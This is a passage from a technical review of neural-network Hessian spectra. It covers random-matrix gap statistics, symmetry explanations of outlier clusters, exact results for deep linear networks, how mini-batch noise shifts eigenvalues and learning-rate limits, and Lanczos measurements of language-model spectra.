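Before comparing gaps, one has to remove the effect of the density, since gaps are small wherever the eigenvalues are crowded. The standard method is called unfolding. Let $N(\lambda)$ be the average number of eigenvalues below $\lambda$. Unfolding replaces each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ with $N(\lambda_i)$, which makes the mean gap 1 everywhere. Another option is to use the ratio of two consecutive gaps, in which the local density cancels. For the GOE this ratio $r$ has a density close to

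$$P(r) = \frac{27\,(r+r^2)}{8\,(1+r+r^2)^{5/2}},$$

compared with $1/(1+r)^2$ for independent points.

### Gaps in trained networks

Lanczos methods cannot resolve individual gaps, so Baskerville and colleagues computed every eigenvalue, which restricted them to small models:

- logistic regression and networks with two or three hidden layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits (7,850 to 20,060 parameters)
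- logistic regression on CIFAR-10 images, using features from a larger pretrained network
- a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with an accuracy of 69%
- a network that predicts bicycle rentals from 13 inputs, trained with squared error

They computed Hessians on batches of 64 examples, used two thirds of the batches to estimate $N(\lambda)$ and unfolded the spectra of the rest. For the gap ratios, they also used Hessians of whole data sets. The histograms followed the GOE curves closely in every case, although none of the densities was semicircular. Neither training nor the choice between training and test data made a visible difference. For the bicycle network, the gap ratios of $G$ also fitted the GOE formula.

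The unfolded gaps agreed with the GOE only after removing eigenvalues smaller than $10^{-20}$, which Baskerville and colleagues treat as zero. In the network with three hidden layers, these made up 29% to 40% of the total. This cutoff may be too low. The Hessian of logistic regression has no residual part, so with ten classes and a batch of 64 images its rank is at most $64\times9 = 576$. The model on pretrained features has 5,130 parameters, so at least 4,554 of its eigenvalues should be exactly zero. A computer returns rounding errors instead, and a symmetric matrix of random errors would have GOE gaps. Rounding errors above the cutoff could therefore account for much of the agreement in the batch Hessians. The ratios from whole data sets are better evidence, because 10,000 test images do not limit the rank in this way.

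### GOE gaps with any density

A Hessian's eigenvalue gaps can follow the GOE even when its eigenvalue density is not semicircular. Baskerville and colleagues drew random loss functions from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values are jointly Gaussian. The Hessian of such a function is a GOE matrix plus a random multiple of the identity. The random multiple shifts all eigenvalues by the same amount, so it doesn't change the gaps between them, but it smears out the density averaged over many functions. In 300 dimensions, some choices of the process gave nearly semicircular densities and others did not. Baskerville and colleagues also added 100 flat directions or 20 outliers. The gap ratios followed the GOE in all cases.

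A small amount of noise is enough to produce GOE gaps. If 10,000 eigenvalues are spread over an interval of length 1, a typical gap is 0.0001. Adding a GOE matrix with a radius of a few hundredths makes neighboring eigenvalues repel each other but hardly changes the density. Proofs that GOE gaps occur in many kinds of random matrices use this effect, which they establish by following the eigenvalues as the noise grows.

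For the same reason, we can infer little about the loss landscape from GOE gaps. They don't determine how many eigenvalues are negative, where the bulk ends or how large the sharpness is, and they don't restore support for the critical loss or the layers of saddles. They are evidence against a Hessian that splits into many unrelated blocks, since eigenvalues from different blocks would not repel each other. Baskerville and colleagues also suggest that training dynamics cannot be reduced to a smaller, simpler set of equations, but this rests on an analogy with chaotic systems.

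Local universality is still useful as an assumption. *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory* models a Hessian as a fixed matrix $A$ plus noise $X$. The noise can have any smooth, bounded density, as long as its eigenvectors are spread evenly over all coordinates, as those of a GOE matrix are. If $A$ has an eigenvalue $\theta$ outside its own bulk, the outlier of the sum lies at

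$$\lambda = \theta + \mathcal R_X\big(-m_A(\theta)\big),$$

where $\mathcal R_X$ is the R-transform of the noise and $m_A$ the Stieltjes transform of $A$, provided that this position is outside the combined bulk. If nearly all eigenvalues of $A$ are zero and $X$ is a GOE matrix, this becomes $\theta + s^2/\theta$, as in Granziol's calculation. The authors compared the theory with the outliers of several large networks and took the results as indirect evidence that their Hessians share these universal properties. Random matrix models can thus do without the semicircle, but they then need the bulk as an input.

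### Clusters from a broken symmetry

Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, explains the clusters by symmetry, without using random matrices. The Hessian of a symmetric problem has repeated eigenvalues, and a small departure from the symmetry splits each repeated eigenvalue into a cluster.

As an illustration, take a $k\times k$ matrix that stays the same however one permutes the $k$ coordinates. All its diagonal entries must then equal some number $a$, and all the others some number $b$. Its eigenvalues are

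$$a + (k-1)\,b \ \text{ (once)}, \qquad a - b \ \ (k-1 \text{ times}).$$

If the coordinates stand for classes that are not quite interchangeable, the second eigenvalue splits into $k-1$ nearby ones.

The symmetry need not be visible in the weights. Arjevani works out an example with two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLU units and two classes. The data are two Gaussian clusters centered at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, so swapping the inputs leaves their distribution unchanged. At the minima he studies, both inputs also enter the first layer with equal weights. Small changes to the weights of the first input therefore affect the loss exactly as the same changes to the weights of the second. Together with similar arguments for the other layers, this forces the nonzero eigenvalues into pairs, unless the output layer has biases:

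| Network | Parameters | Zero eigenvalues | Nonzero eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biases | 12 | 8 | two pairs |
| Biases in the hidden layers | 16 | 10 | three pairs |
| Biases in all layers | 18 | 12 | one pair, four single |

The output biases break the symmetry and split two of the three pairs. The largest pair becomes the two outliers of the full network. The movement of these two eigenvalues is restricted because the new eigenvalues interlace with the old ones each time a parameter is added.

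For $k$ Gaussian clusters with random centers, the symmetric reference has perpendicular centers, chosen as close as possible to the actual ones. Only $2k-1$ eigenvalues of the reference Hessian are not close to zero, which is 29 out of 1,800 for 15 clusters. One eigenvalue has multiplicity $k-1$ and splits into $k-1$ outliers when the centers return to their actual positions. The number of outliers is close to the number of classes, as in the measurements by Sagun and colleagues.

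Arjevani objects to random matrix models mainly because the bulk and the outliers already appear in networks this small, where results for infinite dimensions don't explain them. The models also assume a distribution of Hessians, which doesn't explain what organizes the spectrum at a particular minimum. He also objects to explanations that rely on class labels or on too few samples, because in a regression problem with a single output and unlimited data, many eigenvalues are still zero and the number of outliers grows with the number of inputs.

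### How far the symmetry account reaches

Random matrix theory is compatible with outliers in small networks. For Gaussian mixtures with unlimited data, a small matrix of inner products determines the outliers, and the random part of the theory only adds the effects of limited data. Arjevani's exact results mostly concern the expected loss, which has no sampling noise, so the two accounts largely concern different questions.

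Symmetry arguments and random matrix theory may also have to be used together. Symmetry determines how often an eigenvalue repeats, but its size and how far the repeated eigenvalues split need separate estimates. The split is easy to control only if the real problem is close to the symmetric reference problem. But $k$ random unit vectors in $k$ dimensions are, as a set, far from perpendicular. By the Marchenko-Pastur law with $c=1$, the eigenvalues of their matrix of inner products range from 0 to 4 for large $k$, whereas for perpendicular vectors they would all equal 1. Random matrix theory is therefore also needed to estimate how widely the $k-1$ outliers spread.

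For real images the symmetry is only approximate. In a network trained on MNIST, the eigenvalues formed narrow bands when Arjevani measured lengths in parameter space in a way that matched the symmetry, and wider clusters when he used ordinary lengths. He also applies the method to a simplified AlexNet, a convolutional network, with one channel per convolutional layer. For $10\times10$ images, 91 of the 108 nonzero eigenvalues are exactly equal, again with suitably chosen lengths. The inputs there are Gaussian noise and the target is the sum of their positive parts, so this is little evidence about networks trained on photographs.

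He observed that for a standard Gaussian $x$, the average of $\max(0, x-w)$ has a second derivative of 0.40 at $w=0$, but automatic differentiation returns zero because the function consists of two straight pieces for each single $x$. Averaging over more samples does not help. This affects many of the measurements, since Hessians computed this way for ReLU networks can miss part of the curvature of the expected loss.

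### Exact eigenvalues of deep linear networks

Networks without activation functions allow an exact calculation from the weights and the data. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, use squared error and replace the Hessian with $G$, which is accurate once the loss is small. They also whiten the inputs, which means transforming them so that their sample covariance matrix is exactly $vI$ for some number $v$. For two layers, the eigenvalues are then

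$$\lambda_{ij} = v\,\big(\sigma_i(W_1)^2 + \sigma_j(W_2)^2\big),$$

where $\sigma_i(W)$ is the $i$th singular value of a weight matrix. Pennington and Worah had found the same sums for random weights, but this formula holds for trained weights too. With one weight per layer and $v=1$, it gives the sharpness $a^2+b^2$ of the two-weight network.

The formula also explains most of the zero eigenvalues. The network computes a single matrix product, so $G$ has at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as that product has entries. With 784 inputs, 256 hidden units and ten outputs, this is 7,840 out of 203,264. (Singh and colleagues state a lower limit, but for a hidden layer narrower than the input it omits sums in which only one singular value is zero.)

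For deeper networks, they assume that neighboring layers are balanced, $W_\ell W_\ell^\top = W_{\ell+1}^\top W_{\ell+1}$, which gives all layers the same nonzero singular values. Gradient descent with very small steps preserves this balance. If a network with $L$ layers fits its class labels exactly, its sharpness is

$$L\,v^{1/L}\,\alpha^{1-1/L},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of examples in the largest class. With four layers and $v=1$, the sharpness is 0.71 for ten equally common classes and 2.38 if one class makes up half of the data. The imbalance thus lowers the largest stable learning rate from 2.8 to 0.84.

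Singh and colleagues tested the theory on 5,000 images from each of three data sets. For whitened images, the theory predicted the top ten eigenvalues more accurately as training went on. Sharpness still grew with the share of the largest class when the layers started unbalanced, and results for a tanh network were similar. The formula implies that sharpness does not depend on the number of examples, but Cohen and colleagues had found that it increases with that number. Singh and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the path of training, which their formula does not include.

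The theory failed on raw images, where sharpness no longer followed the share of the largest class. Whitening makes all eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix equal, which removes the spread that the Marchenko-Pastur law describes. A theory for raw inputs would have to include this spread, and predicting it from a limited number of samples requires random matrix theory.

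## Mini-batches: how sampling noise changes the spectrum and the learning rate

Most of the Hessians so far belonged to a whole training set. In ordinary training, however, each step uses only a mini-batch of $B$ examples, and the curvature of the loss on that batch differs from the curvature of the full loss. Granziol, Zohren and Roberts (2020), in *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size*, treat the difference as a random matrix:

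$$H_B = H + E,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian over all $n$ training examples and $E$ is the sampling noise. Each entry of $E$ averages to zero over batches. If an entry of the Hessian varies between examples with variance $\sigma^2$, the corresponding entry of $E$ has variance $\sigma^2(1/B - 1/n)$. The eigenvalues of $E$ then extend to about $\pm2s$, with

$$s^2 = p\,\sigma^2\Big(\frac1B - \frac1n\Big).$$

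The noise vanishes when the batch contains the whole training set. For much smaller batches, $s$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt B$, so quartering the batch size doubles the noise. Small errors matter because of the factor $p$. With ten million parameters and a batch of 100, $s$ is about 316 times $\sigma$.

Granziol and his co-authors prove that $E$ follows the semicircle law if its entries depend on each other only weakly and their variances are not too uneven. They also assume that $H$ has low rank, which approximates measured spectra, where nearly all eigenvalues are close to zero.

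### Where the noise moves an outlier

Suppose that $H = \lambda\,uu^\top$ has a single nonzero eigenvalue $\lambda > 0$ and that the noise is rotation-invariant. As in Granziol's calculation for the spin glass with an added outlier, the condition $m(z) = -1/\lambda$ on the Stieltjes transform of the semicircle then puts an outlier of $H_B$ at

$$z = \lambda + \frac{s^2}{\lambda}.$$

This holds for $\lambda > s$. Otherwise the outlier disappears into the bulk and the largest eigenvalue is $2s$.

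If $Q_E$ is the resolvent of $E$, the outlier's eigenvector $v$ is proportional to $Q_E(z)u$, which gives $(u^\top v)^2 = m^2/m' = 1 - s^2/\lambda^2$. The results below are for $\lambda = 10$ and three noise strengths. The batch sizes assume that $s = 3$ at 1,024 examples and that the training set is much larger.

| Batch size | $s$ | Bulk | Outlier | Squared overlap with $u$ | 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue |
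|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 3 | −6 to 6 | 10.9 | 0.91 | 0.183 |
| 256 | 6 | −12 to 12 | 13.6 | 0.64 | 0.147 |
| 64 | 12 | −24 to 24 | none | 0 | 0.083 |

The full Hessian has no negative eigenvalues in this example, but about half the eigenvalues of each batch Hessian are negative. A minimum of the full loss can therefore look like a saddle on every batch. At a batch size of 64, the steepest direction is due entirely to sampling noise.

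Granziol and colleagues checked the shift on VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100. With batches of 128, the Hessian had clearly larger outliers and a clearly wider bulk than the full-data Hessian. They predicted the batch Hessian's largest eigenvalue from estimates of the Hessian's variance during training, and the predictions stayed within one standard deviation of the measured values. This is a loose test, because finite-size corrections at this batch size are around 30%. The variance grew sharply once the learning rate started to fall, so the gap between batch and full-data sharpness widened late in training.

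### Stochastic gradient descent and the linear rule

Granziol and his co-authors derive a limit on the learning rate from this shift by requiring that a step not raise the loss on its own batch. To second order, this means the learning rate must be below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $H_B$. They argue that for small batches the term $s^2/\lambda$ dominates, which makes the limit proportional to the batch size. Once $\lambda$ dominates, larger batches stop raising the limit.

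The semicircle formula does not support the first half of this argument. It holds only for $s < \lambda$, where $s^2/\lambda$ is always smaller than $\lambda$, so noise can at most double an outlier before the bulk absorbs it. Once $s$ reaches $\lambda$, the largest eigenvalue is $2s$ and the learning rate limit grows only as $\sqrt B$. In the table, going from 256 to 64 examples cuts the limit by 43%, while a linear rule would cut it by 75%. The limit in this model never grows faster than $\sqrt B$ at any batch size.

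A linear rule does follow if the noise has no negative eigenvalues, as in the Gauss-Newton matrix. In linear regression with independent inputs, $p$ parameters and $B$ examples per batch, the bulk of a batch Hessian's eigenvalues ends at $(1+\sqrt{p/B})^2$. For 10,000 parameters this is 1,064 with ten examples and 546 with twenty, so doubling the batch nearly halves the sharpness. Granziol and his co-authors have a second theorem for this kind of noise, which fitted the measured eigenvalues better than the semicircle version.

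Considering many steps instead of one also leads to a linear rule. Suppose that $H$ has the same eigenvalue $\lambda$ in every direction, that each batch brings fresh semicircle noise and that the gradient noise at the minimum is negligible. One step with learning rate $\eta$ then multiplies the expected squared distance to the minimum by

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^2 + \eta^2s^2.$$

This factor is below 1 when $\eta < 2/(\lambda + s^2/\lambda)$. The denominator is the same as the outlier formula, but here it does not require $s < \lambda$, so the limit on $\eta$ is proportional to $B$ when the noise is strong. Meterez and colleagues cite proofs of the same pattern for least-squares regression, where the largest stable learning rate grows linearly with batch size up to a critical batch size.

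The experiments favor the linear rule as well. For VGG-16 without batch normalization, the largest learning rate that worked at a batch size of 128 was 0.01. Granziol and colleagues then changed the learning rate in proportion to the batch size:

- Accuracy stayed about the same for smaller batches and for batches of up to 512.
- It dropped slightly at 1,024 and further at 2,048.
- At 4,096 the network did not train at all.

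Training on smaller batches went badly or diverged when the learning rate was instead reduced in proportion to the square root of the batch size. This counts against the semicircle version of the theory, which allows this scaling when noise dominates. The linear rule also held up to a threshold for WideResNet-28×10, a wider image classifier with batch normalization, on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels.

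When VGG-16 started at twice the largest workable learning rate, the loss fell faster at first, but training soon diverged. Granziol and his co-authors attribute this to the growing variance of the Hessian, which they see as a reason to start with a high rate and lower it later.

### Why adaptive methods follow a square root

Adaptive methods divide the step in each direction by an estimate of the curvature there. Adam, the best-known of them, uses the root mean square of each parameter's recent gradients. To avoid dividing by zero, these methods add a small constant $\delta$, called damping, which is $10^{-8}$ by default in Adam. If the estimate is $\hat\lambda_i$ and the true curvature on the batch is $\lambda_i$, the learning rate has to satisfy

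$$\eta < \frac{2\,(\hat\lambda_i + \delta)}{\lambda_i}.$$

The steepest direction may no longer be the one that limits the learning rate. In the example with $s=3$, the outlier at 10.9 is 1.8 times as large as the edge of the bulk at 6. A direction at the edge sets the lower limit if the outlier's value of $\hat\lambda_i+\delta$ is more than 1.8 times that of the edge direction. Granziol and colleagues expect this to be common, because the bulk contains many directions that change from batch to batch. In VGG-16, Adam's estimates ranged from the damping constant up to about 0.6.

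The limit then becomes $(\hat\lambda_i+\delta)/s$, which grows as $\sqrt B$ if the estimate does not depend on the batch size. With heavy damping, all directions get nearly the same step size, and the outlier sets the limit again. The rule may also fail for very small batches, where the outliers are expected to dominate.

When VGG-16 was trained on CIFAR-100 with Adam, the largest stable learning rate at a batch size of 128 was 0.0004. Scaling this rate with the square root of the batch size gave nearly identical results for batches as small as 16, though training was slightly unstable at 8. With linear scaling, training diverged when the batch size was doubled. It still worked with smaller batches, but test error rose from about 38% to 43% as the learning rate fell.

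These results support the square-root rule but not necessarily the explanation based on the edge of the bulk. Adam computes its estimates from mini-batch gradients, and where noise dominates those gradients, the estimates shrink as $1/\sqrt B$. Adam divides by these estimates, so its steps grow as $\sqrt B$ even at a fixed learning rate. Raising the learning rate as $\sqrt B$ too makes the steps grow in proportion to $B$, matching the linear rule for stochastic gradient descent.

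Another experiment was meant to show that Adam estimates the steepest directions well. With damping set to 1 and momentum of 0.9, the largest stable learning rate was 0.01 for plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), 0.12 for Adam and 0.32 for KFAC. But standard implementations of Adam average past gradients, while standard implementations of SGD sum them, which makes SGD's steps ten times as long at the same learning rate. This difference alone could explain most of Adam's apparent advantage.

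### Testing the formula across batch sizes

*Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory* (Baskerville, Granziol and three co-authors) tests its more general outlier formula, which does not need a semicircle, across batch sizes. The formula requires the noise eigenvectors to be evenly spread, in the sense of a condition called quantum unique ergodicity. For any fixed direction and any fixed number of eigenvectors, the squared components along that direction, multiplied by $p$, must behave like squares of independent standard Gaussians. Researchers have proved this for Wigner matrices, and the paper assumes it for Hessians.

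If the noise shrinks as $B^{-\upsilon}$, an outlier $\theta$ of the Hessian for unlimited data should appear in a batch at about

$$\theta + \frac{\alpha}{B^{\upsilon}} + \frac{\beta}{B^{2\upsilon}}\Big(\frac1\theta + \frac{\gamma}{\theta^2}\Big).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the mean and variance of the noise eigenvalues at $B=1$, and $\gamma$ corrects for a Hessian that is not exactly low-rank. When $\alpha=\gamma=0$ and $\upsilon=\frac12$, the formula reduces to the semicircle case. The same constants apply to every outlier, so the formula predicts them jointly.

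The authors measured the five largest eigenvalues for ten random batches at each of a range of batch sizes and repeated this during training:

| Network and data | At initialization | During training | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28×10, CIFAR-100 | excellent fit | reasonable | good |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | excellent fit | reasonable, then worse | almost complete failure |
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | excellent fit | poor after one epoch | poor |

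Each fit had nine adjustable numbers, five of which were the outliers, so the failures are more informative than the successes. The simpler formula had worked on VGG-16 at a single batch size, so predicting how the eigenvalues change with batch size is evidently harder.

Two of the fitted values also conflict with simple sampling noise. Averaging independent examples should give $\upsilon=\frac12$, but the best exponent was usually different and changed during training, although the paper states elsewhere that $\frac12$ gives roughly the best fit. The noise eigenvalues should average to zero if the batch Hessian is correct on average, but their fitted mean $\alpha$ started near zero and generally grew. These conflicts probably arise because the noise is stronger in some directions than in others. Mini-batch gradients vary mostly in the outlier directions, and the Gauss-Newton part of the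 Hessian is built from such gradients.

### Damping

Noise matters even more to a method that inverts the Hessian, because the smallest eigenvalues then produce the largest steps. Such a method multiplies the gradient by $(H_B+\delta I)^{-1}$, the resolvent of the batch Hessian at $z=-\delta$. A local law states that the resolvent of a random matrix stays close to a fixed matrix even when $z$ is very near the spectrum. *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory* argues that local laws greatly simplify the dynamics of some methods that invert the Hessian and may partly explain their success.

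Semicircle noise shows how this works. If $H$ has low rank and no negative eigenvalues, and $\delta > 2s$, the deterministic equivalent of the inverse is

$$\big(H + \delta' I\big)^{-1}, \qquad \delta' = \tfrac12\Big(\delta + \sqrt{\delta^2 - 4s^2}\Big).$$

For $s=3$ and $\delta=10$, $\delta'$ is 9. Along any direction chosen independently of the noise, the noisy inverse acts like the inverse of the full Hessian with slightly less damping. If $\delta$ is below $2s = 6$, some eigenvalues of $H_B$ lie close to $-\delta$ and the inverse becomes extremely large. The smallest safe damping is therefore proportional to $1/\sqrt B$. A gradient from the same batch is not independent of the noise, so the result applies more directly if the curvature comes from a different batch.

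Damping may also improve accuracy on new data. Since

$$H_B + \delta I = (1+\delta)\Big(\frac{1}{1+\delta}H_B + \frac{\delta}{1+\delta}I\Big),$$

it both lowers the learning rate and pulls the curvature estimate toward the identity. Baskerville argues in his thesis that only the sharp directions of the true loss survive the sampling noise. The overlap formula agrees, since outliers with $\lambda < s$ leave no trace in any single eigenvector. An adaptive method with little damping takes its largest steps in just these unreliable flat directions.

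Adaptive methods often do worse on new data than stochastic gradient descent. Baskerville found that suitable damping eliminated this gap for ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet. For Adam, he raised the damping to $10^{-4}$ on ImageNet and 0.005 on CIFAR-100, both far above the default. He also tested, on VGG-16, a version of KFAC that adjusts its damping to the measured variance of the Hessian every 100 steps.

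### How much data a measured spectrum needs

The same noise affects any Hessian measured on part of the data. Granziol and colleagues enlarged VGG-16's training set a hundredfold with randomly flipped and cropped copies of the images. The extreme eigenvalues shrank slightly, and the rest of the spectrum hardly changed.

Studies of language models seem at first to differ on the effect of sample size. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) examined a 70-million-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open language models. As the sample shrank from 1% of the Pile, Pythia's training text, to 0.1% and then 0.01%, the largest eigenvalue and the share of negative eigenvalues grew at each step. The paper describes the model as trained on these fractions, but the context suggests that only the data used to compute the Hessian varied.

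Two studies from 2026 found that the amount of data had almost no effect on the spectrum. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, using 30 times as much data did not meaningfully change the spectrum of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. Meterez and colleagues saw no significant difference between 10 million and 100 million tokens for their model with 150 million parameters, even among very small eigenvalues.

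The outlier formula can produce both patterns. With $\lambda=10$ again and $s=12$ for the smallest sample, the largest eigenvalue is 24. It drops to 11.4 with ten times as much data and to 10.1 with a hundred times as much. Increasing the data by another factor of 30 lowers it by only about 1%. The lower edge of the bulk rises from $-24$ to $-7.6$ and then to $-2.4$, so the negative eigenvalues also shrink in magnitude.

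This explanation works only if the samples in the 2025 study were much smaller, and it is uncertain whether they were. If the 0.01% sample was drawn from the full Pile, which has about 800 gigabytes of text, it had roughly 20 million tokens, more than the smaller sample of Meterez and his co-authors. In the 160-million-parameter study, however, "1%" meant 1,000 examples from a subset of 100,000. The two Pythia studies share an author, Granziol, and if Finzi and colleagues used the same subset, their smallest sample had only ten examples.

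Even then, noise of equal strength in all directions could not have caused the growth that Finzi and colleagues saw, unless their models differ enormously from those of Meterez and his co-authors. Meterez and his co-authors could resolve eigenvalues about a million times smaller than the largest. Uniform noise would hide eigenvalues much smaller than $s$, and ten times as much data would reduce $s$ by a factor of about three. For the small eigenvalues to stay the same as the data increased, $s$ must already have been around a millionth of the largest eigenvalue at 10 million tokens. With only 1,000 tokens, $s$ would still be a ten-thousandth of the largest eigenvalue, which would shift that eigenvalue by one part in a hundred million.

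A sample covariance matrix with correlated inputs avoids this conflict because directions with little curvature also have little noise. Small samples can then inflate the largest eigenvalues, while large samples still give accurate estimates of the small eigenvalues. This model describes only the Gauss-Newton matrix, so explaining the growth in negative eigenvalues requires a separate model of the noise in the residual part.

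## Language models: spectra from 150 million to 120 billion parameters

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it, so it is a classifier with one class for each token in its vocabulary. Image classifiers have about as many outlier eigenvalues as classes, which means about ten in most of the measurements so far. A language model usually has tens of thousands of classes.

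### Twelve hundred Lanczos steps

Meterez and colleagues measured the most detailed of these spectra, on the model they had used to test quadratic approximations. The model has 150 million parameters, or 168 million with the embedding and unembedding layers, which turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token probabilities. They limited the vocabulary to 8,192 tokens because a standard one of 50,257 would have put 40% of the parameters into these two layers, a far larger share than in larger models. They trained the model with Adam on 3 billion tokens of web text, in batches of 1, 64 or 1,024 sequences of 1,024 tokens each.

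As a rule of thumb, $m$ Lanczos steps resolve eigenvalues down to about $1/m^2$ of the largest. By this rule, the 90 steps Ghorbani and colleagues took on image classifiers resolve eigenvalues about 8,000 times smaller than the largest, and the 1,200 steps Meterez and colleagues took resolve eigenvalues 1.4 million times smaller. Rounding errors spoiled the recurrence after about 100 steps, so Meterez and colleagues stored every Lanczos vector and made each new one orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The vectors for one spectrum filled 750 gigabytes of memory across 16 graphics processors.

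### The preconditioned Hessian

Let $P$ be the diagonal matrix of Adam's divisors, the root mean squares of each parameter's recent gradients. Without momentum, a step is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta P^{-1}\nabla L(\theta)$. Podorozhny (2026), in *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall*, uses a change of variables to show which curvature matters for such steps. Let $\varphi = P^{1/2}\theta$, and suppose that $P$ changes slowly enough to count as constant. Multiplying the update by $P^{1/2}$ gives

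$$\varphi \leftarrow \varphi - \eta\,P^{-1/2}\nabla L(\theta) = \varphi - \eta\,\nabla_\varphi L.$$

This is plain gradient descent in the variable $\varphi$. The second derivatives with respect to $\varphi$ form the preconditioned Hessian,

$$H_P = P^{-1/2} H P^{-1/2}.$$

The largest stable learning rate is therefore 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $H_P$. With Adam's usual momentum of 0.9, the numerator is 38 instead of 2, because Adam averages past gradients instead of summing them. Replacing $H$ with $G$ gives the preconditioned Gauss-Newton matrix $G_P$. Meterez and colleagues measured $H$, $G$, $H_P$ and $G_P$.

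### A head the size of the vocabulary

Let $\lambda_i$ denote the $i$th largest eigenvalue. In the runs with batches of 1 and 64, the spectrum split into a head and a tail near $i = 8{,}192$, the size of the vocabulary. The eigenvectors of the head lay mostly in the unembedding layer, which has a separate set of weights for each token.

The head thus corresponds to the class outliers in image classifiers. Meterez and colleagues relate it to neural collapse, the tendency of a classifier's features to gather around their class means late in training. The head contains only 0.005% of the eigenvalues, but these number 8,192, far too many to treat as a low-rank signal of fixed size.

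The split disappeared in the run with batches of 1,024, which Meterez and colleagues attribute to Adam. Under neural collapse, the curvature of the unembedding layer lines up with individual weights, so dividing each weight's gradient by a suitable number can even out the curvature. With large batches, Adam's divisors grow in proportion to the curvature and remove the differences completely. With small batches, the divisors grow only as the square root of the curvature, so part of the spectrum's head remains.

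### A power-law tail

Beyond the head, the eigenvalues follow a power law,

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha},$$

with $\alpha \approx 0.96$ for the Gauss-Newton matrix and $\alpha \approx 0.65$ for the Hessian. The spectra hardly changed during the second half of training. Between ranks $10^5$ and $10^7$, the tails of the Gauss-Newton matrices from all three batch sizes had the same shape, with or without preconditioning, and differed only by a constant factor. The eigenvectors there were spread over the different types of layer roughly in proportion to their numbers of parameters.

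Eigenvalues that follow a power law in their rank also have a power-law density. The number of eigenvalues above $\lambda$ is proportional to $\lambda^{-1/\alpha}$, so the density is proportional to $\lambda^{-1-1/\alpha}$, or about $\lambda^{-2}$ for the Gauss-Newton matrix. Most eigenvalues are therefore very small, and the spectrum has no apparent lower edge in the resolved range.

The measured Gauss-Newton spectrum is much wider than the Marchenko-Pastur law predicts. Meterez and colleagues computed the matrices on 10 million tokens. If each of the 8,192 outputs for each token counts as a sample, as in Pennington and Bahri's model, the dimension ratio is $c = 0.002$ and the whole spectrum should lie between 0.91 and 1.09 times its mean. If each token counts only once, $c$ is about 17 and the nonzero eigenvalues should differ by a factor of at most 2.7. In the measured Gauss-Newton matrix,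 the eigenvalue at rank $10^5$ is about 80 times the one at rank $10^7$.

The assumption of independent inputs of equal variance fails here. The deterministic equivalent for a general covariance $C$ allows a power law if the eigenvalues of $C$ already follow one. The theory then describes how sampling distorts the power law, but the exponent has to be measured. As in the image classifiers, the many eigenvalues of $G$ near zero rule out Pennington and Bahri's critical loss.

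The tail also changes the estimate of training time. At its largest stable learning rate, plain gradient descent multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1 - 2\lambda/\lambda_{\max}$ at each step. The run with batches of 64 took about 46,000 steps. On a fixed quadratic loss, that many steps reduce the error to 37% of its initial size or less only if $\lambda$ is at least $\lambda_{\max}/92{,}000$, and the spectrum extends well below this value.

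### Where the remaining loss is

Slow directions matter only if they contain much of the loss. For a quadratic loss with minimum value $L^*$ and gradient $g$,

$$L - L^* = \sum_i \frac{(v_i^\top g)^2}{2\lambda_i}.$$

Meterez and colleagues started Lanczos from the gradient instead of a random vector to estimate the individual terms of this sum at the end of training. They found that the terms fall off as $i^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ between 0.1 and 0.2 for $G_P$ and between 0.3 and 0.6 for $H_P$.

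Theories of learning with power-law spectra usually assume $\beta > 1$, which keeps the sum finite in infinite dimensions. With $\beta = 0.15$, ten times as many directions contain about seven times as much excess loss, so the remaining loss is spread over a huge number of shallow directions. This fits Song, Ahn and Yun's finding that networks train about as well without the part of each update in the steepest directions.

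### How long a local model stays accurate

Besides the quadratic built from $G$, Meterez and colleagues tested a linearized model, which replaces the network with its first-order expansion but keeps the cross-entropy loss. Training this model is logistic regression with the network's gradients as inputs. The table shows the share of the full token budget over which each approximation predicted the decrease in loss to within 10%. Each test lasted a tenth of the run, so the largest possible share is 10%.

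| Batch size | Approximation | From 50% of training | From 70% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | linearized | 1.0% | 4.5% | 10% |
| 1 | quadratic | 0 | 1.0% | 9.0% |
| 64 | linearized | 1.0% | 3.5% | 10% |
| 64 | quadratic | 0 | 1.9% | 8.4% |
| 1,024 | linearized | 2.3% | 7.7% | 10% |
| 1,024 | quadratic | 1.9% | 4.8% | 10% |

The linearized model does better than the quadratic in the middle of training because it lets the weight that cross-entropy gives each example change with the predictions. The quadratic freezes these weights along with the network's gradients. In all these runs the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak. With a constant learning rate, the approximations followed the true loss very poorly. Meterez and colleagues suspect this is related to the edge of stability.

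### Two ways to be at the edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues first observed the edge of stability, where the sharpness stays near $2/\eta$, in full-batch gradient descent. They later found the same behavior in full-batch Adam, measuring sharpness with the preconditioned Hessian. Language models train on mini-batches, where sampling noise can also cause divergence.

The stability limit for fresh semicircle noise on each batch, $\eta\,(\lambda + s^2/\lambda) < 2$, shows how the two causes combine. If the training set is much larger than the batch, $s^2 = v/B$ for some constant $v$, and the limit becomes

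$$\eta\lambda + \frac{\eta}{B}\cdot\frac{v}{\lambda} < 2.$$

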